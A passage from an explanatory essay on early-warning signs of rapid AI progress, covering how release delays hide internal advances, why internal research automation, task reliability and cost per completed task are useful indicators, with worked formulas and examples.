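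The public would get less time than that if developers delayed releasing their models. Suppose superintelligence arrives a year after a company automates its coding, and the company holds back its models for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Outsiders who judge AI by released models would learn of the automation only five months before superintelligence arrived.

An AI company's staff see its progress first, and government testers, outside assessors and selected customers may see it next. According to Bove, Anthropic promised after the June suspension to give federal authorities its leading models before release. Such access helps the public only if the people who have it can report what they find. METR could publish its conclusion that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence.

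### Which indicators would give notice?

**Internal use** should give the earliest notice. The most useful figures would be how much of a company's research AI can do without help, and how much that speeds up the research. The share of code that AI writes is less useful, because writing code may not be the bottleneck. Companies have commercial reasons to hide all these figures. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra argues that society needs early warning systems and rules that make AI companies more transparent.

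**Reliability** should give notice that people are about to let AI work alone. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 20 hours, and its mistakes come at a constant rate as it works. Its chance of success on a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/20).

One AI model succeeds 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 3 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 17 minutes. If these lengths double every 131 days, which is METR's estimate of the recent pace, the model's successors will reach 99 percent on 20-hour tasks about 2.2 years later. Real mistakes are less regular than this calculation assumes, so it is only a rough guide, but AI could take a long time to go from the first impressive demonstrations to dependable work.

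The kind of task also matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, when the work is easy to check, AI can manage software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's tests suggest. Its author had expected a factor of only four. People who judge AI by a single headline figure for reliability could therefore overlook the jobs where it is about to be most useful.

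**Cost per completed task** combines price and reliability, so it is probably the best guide to uptake. If each attempt costs a, checking it costs k, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of a finished job is

(a + k) / p.

If an AI attempt at a job costs $10, an expert charges $40 to check it, and a person could do the whole job for $60, AI is cheaper only if more than 83 percent of its attempts succeed. If a computer can check the work for almost nothing, AI is cheaper once about 17 percent of attempts succeed. This helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in programming and in mathematics with formal proofs, and it suggests that other kinds of work may change soon after someone finds a cheap way to check the results.

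Outsiders can measure this cost for any released model and estimate when it will fall below what people charge, but they can't do this for a model that only its developer uses. Failing to notice when that happens may matter most for AI research.
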